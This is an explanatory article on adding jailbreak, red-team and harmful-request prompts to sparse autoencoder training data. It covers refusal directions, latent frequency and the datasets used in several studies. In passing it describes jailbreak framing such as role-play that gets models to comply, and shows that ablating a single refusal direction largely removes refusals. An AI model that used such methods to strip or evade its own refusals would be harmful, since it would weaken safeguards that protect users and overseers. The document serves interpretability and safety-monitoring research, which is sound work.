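# Jailbreak, red-team and harmful-request prompts as training data for sparse autoencoders

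## What do a sparse autoencoder and a refusal direction measure?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers also call it a dictionary and call each of its learned units a latent. They hope that single latents will match ideas a person can recognise, such as a bridge, a programming error or a request for help with a crime. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreak framing, such as a role-play or a hypothetical, that gets a model to comply anyway. If a dictionary had latents for refusal, for categories of harm and for jailbreak framing, engineers could monitor or adjust them while the model runs.

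A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, learns from the activations a model produces as it processes text. Its makers usually use general web text, but some add harmful requests, jailbreaks and red-team prompts (prompts that testers write to provoke unsafe behaviour). It is an open question whether these additions produce latents that a dictionary trained only on web text lacks. To judge the answers, a reader needs to know what a dictionary computes and how researchers locate refusal inside a model without one.

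### From a prompt to an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. It turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of layer $l$ on token $i$ as

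$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token separately. Both steps add to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total through the layers is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector read from this stream at one layer and one token, and dictionaries are usually trained on activations. The activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt, because attention can draw on all the tokens before it.

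Developers train a base model on a huge corpus of text, then fine-tune it on conversations to make a chat model. The conversation is still one sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*. A chat template turns the list of messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* lists four such tokens for Gemma models. One opens a turn, one closes it, and two identify the speaker as user or model. A few more tokens usually follow the last word of a user's message, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's.

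*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal rates on the same harmful requests with and without the template tokens that follow the request. Without those tokens, the rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B. Much of what a refusal latent should capture therefore happens on tokens that ordinary web text does not contain.

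### What the dictionary computes

Two hypotheses motivate sparse autoencoders, both described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The first is that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. The second, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If both are true, a single coordinate of an activation will seldom mean anything by itself, and a method that recovers the directions should identify concepts better than one that looks at single coordinates.

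The standard design has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the baseline as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

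The encoder produces $z$, a list of $n$ latent activations, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation $z_j$ by that latent's direction $d_j$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

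The squared term is the reconstruction error. The $L_1$ term is the sum of the latent activations, and it pushes most of them to zero, more strongly as $\lambda$ grows. Training uses no labels, so the autoencoder learns directions that help reconstruct the training activations while keeping the $L_1$ term small, whether or not those directions mean anything to a person.

The $L_1$ term penalises the size of the latent activations as well as their number, so it shrinks the ones that remain non-zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem with the TopK encoder, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Because $k$ directly sets the number of active latents, the loss is just the reconstruction error. In their comparisons, TopK reconstructed model activations better than the ReLU baseline at the same sparsity, and the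 gap grew with scale.

A few numbers recur whenever researchers compare dictionaries. $L_0$ is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance, in the form that *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the activation; a perfect reconstruction scores 1. A dead latent is one that has stopped activating, and a common test is silence over 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model from Anthropic. All three had fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents were dead in the dictionary with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, so simply building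 a wider dictionary does not guarantee many more usable latents. Better training helps: Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents with no countermeasures, but only 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 after they changed the initialisation and added a loss term that gives dead latents some of the leftover error to model.

Another measure, loss recovered, tracks how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the scale so that a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream makes a model predict text very badly. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, but when its reconstructions replaced the true activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about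 as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

All these figures are averages over some evaluation text. If harmful requests make up a tiny share of that text, a dictionary can handle them badly and still score well. A dictionary is also only one of several possible decompositions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that those with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. So if one dictionary has a refusal latent and another lacks it, the cause could be the training text or the random starting weights.

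### From activations to a label

Training does not label a latent. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues show the top 20 passages for each latent they discuss. For the best-known of these latents, almost all of the strongest activations were on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations also included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues found that latents were generally less specific at low activation.

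The top passages show whether the concept is present when the latent is strongly active. They are much weaker evidence of whether the latent activates every time the concept appears, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. Gao and colleagues describe a related problem. One latent activated at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated scoring method gave a high mark to the explanation "stop", which is far too broad. Both problems would matter if someone wanted to use a latent as a detector. A "harmful request" latent might miss half of all harmful requests, or it might respond to only some of what its label covers, and the top 20 passages would not reveal either problem.

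Labels also depend on the text used to produce them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined single neurons of BERT, an early language model, and found that the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly suggested a clear pattern in one dataset and an unrelated one in another. Likewise, a sparse autoencoder latent that looks like "talk of weapons" on web text could look like something else on a set of jailbreaks, so it is worth checking which text produced the label.

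A label can also accurately describe the text that activates a latent but not the latent's effect on the model's output. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) warns that explanations based on activating text can fail to predict what happens when someone changes the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, says that such a description of a latent "is a hypothesis about its behavior". It separates three claims that people often conflate and that each need their own test: that a latent predicts a behaviour, that intervening on the latent changes the behaviour, and that the latent is part of how the model itself produces the behaviour.

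### The refusal direction

Refusal offers something unusual in this field, a target that researchers can locate without any dictionary. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, ran both through a chat model, and subtracted the mean activations:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

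They did this at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then kept the candidate vector that worked best on separate validation prompts. Many later papers use the last position of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. The vector $r$ is the refusal direction, and $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1.

Suppose a toy model's activations have three numbers each, and they average $(4, 3, 1)$ on harmful prompts and $(1, -1, 1)$ on harmless ones. The averages differ by $r = (3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Take a new activation $x = (2, 1, 5)$, and suppose a dictionary has a latent whose direction $d_j$ equals $\hat{r}$ and whose activation on $x$ is $z_j = 1.5$.

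| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projection: how far $x$ extends along the direction | $\hat{r} \cdot x$ | $2$ |
| Ablation: remove that component | $x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$ | $(0.8, -0.6, 5)$ |
| Addition: push $x$ towards the harmful mean | $x + r$ | $(5, 5, 5)$ |
| Clamping the latent to $c = 6.5$ | $x + (c - z_j)\,d_j$ | $(5, 5, 5)$ |
| Clamping the latent to $c = 0$ | $x + (c - z_j)\,d_j$ | $(1.1, -0.2, 5)$ |

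Clamping is the intervention specific to dictionaries. O'Brien and colleagues fix one latent at a chosen value, leave the others alone, decode, and add back the part of $x$ that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. This simplifies to the formula in the table. The effect varies from token to token. Where the latent was inactive, clamping adds the full $c\,d_j$, even in the middle of a harmless sentence. In this example, clamping to zero is weaker than ablation because the encoder registered only 1.5 of the 2 units along the direction. Addition and clamping are both forms of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs.

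Arditi and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction causes refusal by ablating and adding it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction largely stopped the models from refusing a separate set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The result gave researchers a benchmark for sparse autoencoder dictionaries, since a good dictionary should be able to express a direction with that much influence in a few latents.

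In the contrast sets used to compute the refusal direction, the model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, so the difference of means does not separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished the two by using harmful prompts that a model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses. At the last token of the instruction, activations on these prompts grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, and at the last template token they grouped by whether the model would refuse. To test causation, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless prompts with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along a direction taken from the instruction's last token moved the answer towards yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no. A dictionary could therefore contain a latent for harmful content without one for the coming refusal, or the reverse.

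Later work also finds more than one refusal-related direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) identified several that act independently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that ablating the end-of-prompt direction in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B coherently reversed only 4% of refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reconciliation. Its directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance differed clearly, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical), but steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way.

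### Linear probes and the training text

The usual rival to a dictionary latent is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. To detect harmful intent, they collect activations from prompts labelled harmful or harmless and fit a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the harmful prompts and near 0 for the rest; $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. Gao and colleagues use a one-latent version, $\sigma(w z_j + b)$, to ask whether any single latent in a dictionary already does the job. A probe that succeeds shows that the information is present in the activation. It does not show that the model uses the information.

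To build a probe or a refusal direction, someone must first choose harmful prompts. A dictionary can be trained without them, which is much of its appeal, but it learns only from the activations its training text produces. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a report on dictionaries for a small chat model, gives the intuition that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile, a large web-text collection, but that harmful instructions are much rarer. Web text also lacks the chat template's control tokens unless the dictionary's makers wrap each passage in the template. Can a dictionary trained on such text still learn latents for refusal and jailbreak framing, or must its training data include harmful and jailbreak prompts?

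## Why might a dictionary trained on web text lack latents for harmful requests?

A large model represents far more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so most concepts don't get their own latent. Concepts that are rare in the training text are much less likely to get one, and harmful requests are rare in web text.

### The frequency argument

Training minimises a loss averaged over every token in the training text. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out what this implies under two simplifying assumptions: each latent serves only one concept, and different concepts occupy perpendicular directions. The average loss then splits into one term per concept,

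$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens where concept $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss the concept causes each time it appears. Training then amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the concepts.

In the simplest case, a concept is either absent or present with strength 1, and a single latent reconstructs it perfectly. Each appearance of a concept adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary has no latent for it, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it does. A latent for concept $i$, which appears on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, therefore reduces the average loss per token by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. Since $\lambda$ is the same for every concept, the best dictionary of $N$ latents gives one to each of the $N$ most common concepts. A latent for a concept that appears on one token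 in a thousand reduces the loss 10,000 times as much as a latent for a concept that appears on one token in 10 million, even if the rarer concept is a request for help with a weapon.

### What Anthropic measured

Templeton and colleagues tested whether their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were more likely to have latents for concepts that appear more often in training text. They used 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they gave Claude a short phrase and took the five latents most active on the phrase's last token. Claude then wrote a description of each latent, and a human rater decided whether any description singled out the concept. They also counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the dictionaries' training text.

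Common names almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a name's chance of having a latent passed 50% when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still activate). The live counts below for the two smaller dictionaries are calculated from their shares of dead latents.

| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | Frequency at which a latent becomes more likely than not |
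|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | slightly below 1 token in 1 million |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 12 million | slightly below 1 token in 12 million |

After Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided. By extrapolation, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

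The dictionaries' training text closely resembled the text Anthropic had used to pretrain Claude, so a name that was rare in one was also rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues therefore could not tell from this evidence whether rarity in the dictionaries' text or in Claude's mattered. Adding jailbreaks to a dictionary's training mixture does not change what Claude was pretrained on, so it can help only if the dictionary's own text matters.

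Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, come closer to separating the two. They took a dictionary with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B and fine-tuned copies of it on different text, without changing the model. One copy was trained on general web text and another on 13.9 million tokens from the same web collection, chosen for their similarity to a small sample of physics papers. At the same sparsity, the second copy's latents covered more of the rare words in physics papers, and a version of the experiment on toxic text gave similar results. This is good evidence that the text used to train a dictionary matters. It is weaker evidence about harmful requests, which can consist entirely of common words, because the coverage measure tests vocabulary. It counts a word as covered if it is among the ten words that some latent most strongly promotes.

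### A toy example of oversampling

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the concept at rank $r$ has frequency $C/r$, where $C$ is a constant, and that a dictionary with 100,000 latents covers exactly the top 100,000 ranks. A type of harmful request at rank 1,000,000 gets no latent. Now the dictionary's makers oversample it 100 times. Its frequency becomes

$$100 \times \frac{C}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{C}{10{,}000}$$

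which puts it at about rank 10,000, well inside the dictionary. The concept that was at rank 100,000 loses its latent. With only 5,000 latents, the same oversampling would not be enough, and with 2 million it would be unnecessary. In this toy world, oversampling 100 times makes a difference only for dictionaries with between about 10,000 and 1,000,000 latents.

The size of the jump depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If it fell as $1/r^{1.5}$, the rate in a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the request would reach only about rank 46,000. They also measured how often latents activate in Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of dictionaries. In one with 16,000 latents, frequency fell roughly as $1/r^{0.74}$ between ranks 100 and 10,000. At that rate, the request would reach about rank 2,000. But the slope for latents may not match the slope for concepts, so the toy example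 is not a sound basis for choosing a real oversampling rate.

The toy also treats every appearance of every concept as equally valuable. In practice the size of the activation matters. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation. Without a latent, the squared error is $a^2$. With a latent at activation $z$, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The average saving per token is then

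$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

for any $a$ above $\lambda/2$. Below that size the sparsity penalty outweighs the benefit, and the concept gets no latent however common it is. When $\lambda$ is small, a concept that moves the activation three times as far can be nine times rarer and still save as much. If refusal moves the activation a long way, it could therefore get a latent at a frequency where a chemical element would not.

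If a dictionary already has latents for correlated concepts, such as drugs and questions, they may reconstruct much of the activation from a question about making drugs, which leaves less error for a dedicated latent to remove. Oversampling also raises the frequency of everything else in the added prompts, so a hundred jailbreaks with the same role-play opening could easily produce a latent for that opening. Muhamed and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained repeatedly on their small physics sample. Results improved on similar papers but worsened on physics questions in another format.

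### Talk of harm and requests for harm

Harm is a common subject on the web, so a dictionary trained on web text should have latents for it. One trained on the Pile for a small chat model did have a latent for general references to harm. A harmful request to an assistant is more specific, because it involves a user asking the model for help and the model being about to refuse.

The difference should be clearest on the control tokens after the user's message. A given chat template puts the same tokens there whether the message asks for a recipe or a weapon, so any difference in their activations must come through attention to the earlier text. Zhao and colleagues found that the last of these tokens mainly encodes the coming refusal. Wrapping web passages in the template supplies the tokens, but the activations on them will seldom resemble this refusal state if the passage is, for example,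 a football report.

As a rough estimate, the refusal state would have to occur on about one token in 33,000, or 3,000 tokens in every 100 million, for a dictionary with 32,768 live latents. This makes the large assumption that Anthropic's threshold for names also holds for refusal. If each refused request is followed by five control tokens that carry the state, the training mixture would need about 600 refused requests per 100 million tokens. That is a small addition to a chat-log dataset, but unmodified web text would supply none.

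Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did. The frequency argument then predicts that a modest number of harmful prompts will produce a general refusal latent before latents for separate categories, because every refused request is an example of refusal but only some concern a given category, such as drugs. Jailbreaks may contribute less to the refusal latent, because Zhao and colleagues found that some of them weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Successful jailbreaks would mostly supply examples of harmful content and the framing around it.

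Even if a web-text dictionary lacks a latent specific to harmful requests, it may have one that helps to produce refusals. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude with text that contained no conversations in its Human/Assistant format, but they still found a latent for harm in general, which was active on text about drugs, theft, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make an illegal drug, this latent had the largest estimated effect of any on the word "cannot" in Claude's reply. The researchers also found latents for dialogue and for chatbots that activated on prompts in the Human/Assistant format. Chat training seems to reuse some directions that web text already activates.

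### Four explanations for a missing latent

The model may not represent the concept. This is most plausible for a base model, which has not been trained to refuse. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a dictionary that learns a separate direction in each model for every latent. Several chat-specific latents concerned refusal, and different latents responded most strongly to different triggers. However, the standard $L_1$ training method wrongly marked many other latents as chat-specific, so it is easy to overstate what a base model lacks. If the concept is absent, adding prompts cannot help, because training a dictionary does not change the model. A linear probe is a sensible first check, preferably at several layers, because Zhao and colleagues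 saw strong refusal signals in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2.

Alternatively, the model may represent the concept, but nothing in the training text evokes it. In the formula above, $p_i$ is then zero, and widening the dictionary doesn't help because a latent for the concept would not reduce the error. Adding prompts that evoke the concept is the obvious fix, provided that they appear in the chat template and the model enters the relevant state. Researchers could test for this problem by running the training text through the model and checking whether any activations extend as far along the refusal direction as they do on harmful prompts.

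The concept may also be spread over many latents. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary could represent New York City with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) report some evidence that several latents together cover broad topics. The dictionary might then reconstruct a harmful request well without any single latent detecting it. Adding harmful prompts to the training data might help, because one latent can incur a smaller $L_1$ penalty than several. Four perpendicular latents with activations of 0.5 add up to a vector of length 1 and incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, whereas a single dedicated latent incurs $\lambda$. But a dedicated latent would reduce only the penalty, since the reconstruction was already good, and more examples can also lead to finer division. Templeton and colleagues found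 that a single San Francisco latent became two in their middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. A harmful-request latent could split in the same way, by subject or by wording.

Finally, the concept may be present in the training text but too rare for a dictionary of that size. Claude could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A wider dictionary should help, but Anthropic suggests that the concepts still missing may outnumber the 13 million latents it had found by at least a hundred to one, and that some may be too rare ever to recover. Extra latents may also go to concepts the dictionary already covers. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a common concept with many gradations took up nearly all the extra latents, and a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. They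 doubt that real dictionaries behave this badly, because in their more realistic tests such a concept used only about two latents per dimension.

Adding prompts can fix this kind of rarity with much less compute than widening the dictionary. A dictionary needs roughly ten times as many live latents to reach a concept ten times rarer. If it also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, it needs ten times as much training text. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises about a hundredfold. Oversampling the concept tenfold makes it about ten times more frequent and adds only the compute needed to process the extra prompts.

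## Which harmful and adversarial prompts are used, and how are they added to training?

Researchers who add harmful requests to a sparse autoencoder's training data usually take them from a few public collections rather than write new ones. Other teams built these collections to train safety filters or test chat models. The collections differ in whether they contain real or synthetic prompts, whole conversations or single sentences, and jailbreak framing or only plain requests. Most contain far less text than a sparse autoencoder needs for training.

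### The prompt collections

Chat logs contain requests from real users. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations between members of the public and 25 chat models, which a research group recorded on its demo sites in 2023. Each message comes with labels from OpenAI's moderation tool, and anyone downloading the data must first accept a licence. WildChat consists of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who let researchers record their chats in exchange for free access. Its open version omits conversations that automatic filters flagged as toxic, so it may contain few harmful requests. Researchers have to apply for the full version.

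Even unfiltered chat logs are mostly harmless. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested toxicity classifiers on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 queries from users of the LMSYS site. Human annotators marked 7.33% of the queries as toxic. That label covers racism and self-harm, so a chat model might refuse a smaller share.

Red-team prompts are much more concentrated. In 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 transcripts in which paid workers tried to get its models to give harmful replies, then rated how successful each attack was. The transcripts are publicly available in HH-RLHF, a larger collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The attacks predate ChatGPT and the jailbreaks its users later invented.

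WildJailbreak, from the Allen Institute for AI, is synthetic. Its makers gathered jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and had language models apply them to plain requests. It has four parts:

| | Plain wording | Jailbreak framing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless request | 50,050 | about 79,000 |

The harmless half of the prompts is as useful for training a dictionary as the harmful half. If every role-play in the training text contained a harmful request, one latent could represent both the role-play and the harm, with a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents. Separate latents become worthwhile when role-plays also appear with harmless requests and harmful requests also appear without role-plays.

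WildGuardMix, from the same institute, has about 87,000 training examples, most of them synthetic. Its labels cover whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. The institute asks users to accept its terms before downloading either collection.

ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts also appear in training mixtures, but they contain hardly any requests. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about demographic groups, many of them hateful. RealToxicityPrompts contains the beginnings of sentences from web text, with toxicity scores. Both add talk of harm, which web text already contains.

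Three small benchmarks, all free to download, contain harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 200 of which are standard plain-text requests. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, some borrowed from the other two, and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Researchers built these benchmarks to compare attacks and defences, which requires only a few hundred well-chosen prompts.

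They are not enough to train a dictionary. Suppose that each request is 20 tokens long. AdvBench, the 200 standard requests from HarmBench and the 100 harmful ones from JailbreakBench then come to

$$(520 + 200 + 100) \times 20 = 16{,}400 \text{ tokens}$$

The smallest training run described below used 20 million tokens. The 820 requests would have to repeat about 1,200 times to reach that total. A dictionary with 12,288 latents would have 15 latents for every request, so it could do well by memorising the requests.

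Jailbreak templates add many prompts but little variety. Putting each of the 820 requests into 50 templates gives 41,000 prompts, or about 8 million tokens at 200 tokens each. But each template appears 820 times and each request 50 times, so by the frequency argument, the autoencoder should learn latents for the templates before it learns latents for the requests.

### Four training mixtures

O'Brien and colleagues, who steered refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, used by far the largest mixture of the four, with 2,583,969 examples and about 2.01 billion tokens. The counts below are calculated from the published shares.

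| Text | Share of examples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (general web text) | 86.01% | 2,222,000 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.59% | 144,000 |
| WildChat | 4.80% | 124,000 |
| WildJailbreak | 1.65% | 42,600 |
| ToxiGen | 1.45% | 37,500 |
| WildGuardMix, training split | 0.50% | 12,900 |

WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix together supply about 55,500 examples, or 2.15% of the total. Their share of the tokens is probably smaller, because the average example in the mixture is 778 tokens long and most jailbreak prompts are much shorter. If these examples contained only prompts and averaged 150 tokens, they would make up 0.4% of the tokens.

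By the rough threshold from Anthropic's work on names, a dictionary with 24,576 live latents would need the refusal state to appear on about 82,000 of the 2.01 billion tokens to learn a refusal latent. With five control tokens after each request, that means about 16,400 refused requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that Phi-3 Mini refuses 58% of WildGuardMix's unsafe test prompts. If it refuses harmful requests at the same rate here, and half of the 55,500 examples are harmful, the mixture supplies about 16,200 refused requests. The close match is a coincidence, since either number could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Still, the estimate suggests that a 2% share is not obviously more than enough, and that refused requests in the chat logs could matter as much as the jailbreaks added on purpose.

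In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained a dictionary for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on 67,109 harmful and 67,109 harmless prompts, with no web text. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and the first half of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Half of WildJailbreak's 132,778 harmful prompts is 66,389, and AdvBench has 520, which leaves 200 for HarmBench. The two benchmarks therefore contributed about 1% of the harmful prompts. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, which has about 52,000 instructions, and harmless WildJailbreak prompts made up the rest.

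The prompts contain very little text for training a dictionary. Habibi and colleagues trained for 20 million tokens with a context of 96 tokens. If each prompt were cut to 96 tokens, the set would contain at most 12.9 million tokens, so training must have either repeated some prompts or split long ones into pieces. Splitting would be a particular problem for jailbreaks, because it could separate a harmful request near the end of a long role-play from the text that sets it up.

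Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained a dictionary on about 73 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. About 37 million came from FineWeb and 33 million from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. Harmful text supplied about 1.8 million, or 2.5%:

| Source | Texts | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain harmful requests | 51,000 | 1.2 million |
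| WildGuardMix, harmful but not adversarial | 24,000 | 544,000 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic samples | 47,000 | 65,000 |

Another 464,000 activations came from safe and unsafe responses written by a different model. Morise excluded the adversarial prompts in both WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. This dictionary was therefore trained on many harmful requests but little deliberate jailbreak framing, even though it was meant for steering the model's responses to jailbreaks.

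Li and colleagues trained a dictionary on about 711,000 unique queries from collections such as ShareGPT, UltraChat and HH-RLHF, and used it to find gaps in other training data, not to study refusal. The queries averaged 178 tokens, and the training portion contained about 113 million tokens. Any red-team prompts in this mixture came from HH-RLHF, whose red-team part they used elsewhere in their work as a source of toxic queries.

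| Dictionary | Model | Latents | Training text | Deliberately harmful or adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini | 24,576 | 2.01 billion tokens | 2.15% of examples, plus ToxiGen |
| Habibi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 12,288 | 20 million tokens | 50% of prompts |
| Morise | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 65,536 | 73 million averaged activations | 2.5% of activations, plus unsafe responses |
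| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 65,536 | 113 million tokens | Possibly some in HH-RLHF |

The four dictionaries differ in model, size and amount of text as well as in their share of harmful prompts, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the prompts.

Morise comes closest to a comparison within one study. A second dictionary, for the same model and layer, used the same amount of FineWeb and UltraChat text but replaced the safety text with 7.3 million activations from responses about debate topics. About 33,000 of its 65,536 latents activated at least once during training, compared with 25,000 in the safety dictionary. The second dictionary was also trained on about 4 million more activations, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of harmful text. Still, most of the safety dictionary's latents never activated during training, which makes them dead even by a lenient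 test.

### Ways to add the prompts

The simplest approach is to train only on harmful and harmless prompts, as Habibi and colleagues did. Their run used only about a hundredth as many tokens as the mixture for Phi-3 Mini. This approach leaves out anything found only in web text, so the dictionary may reconstruct ordinary documents badly. That may be acceptable for studying refusal on short prompts, but the dictionary would be a poor basis for a monitor that has to run on all of a model's input.

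Mixing avoids this. If added prompts make up a share $s$ of the tokens, a concept with frequency $p$ in the original text and $q$ in the prompts has a new frequency of

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

Suppose the refusal state is absent from web text but occurs on 1% of the tokens in the added prompts. If those prompts make up $s = 0.4\%$ of the training tokens, the refusal state occurs on 1 token in 25,000. Every concept in the web text becomes only 0.4% rarer, so a small share of harmful prompts has very little effect on the rest of the dictionary. Oversampling means raising $s$ above the topic's share of ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues oversampled conversations because their safety tests were conversations, and they added enough text for the training loss to level off. They call the best mixture an open question.

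Developers who already have a good dictionary trained on web text can fine-tune it instead, as Muhamed and colleagues did for physics and toxic text. Google DeepMind has also fine-tuned dictionaries on chat data. Fine-tuning avoids most of the compute needed for the original training, but it changes the existing latents. A latent that responded to chemistry before may respond to requests about drugs afterwards, so its old label needs checking. Repeated training on a small collection can also worsen results on the same subject in other formats, as it did with physics.

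Another approach leaves the original dictionary alone and trains a small second one on what it misses. For each harmful prompt, the makers compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$, train the second dictionary to produce an approximation $\hat{e}$, and use the sum

$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The old latents and their labels stay valid, and all the new latents are in one place.

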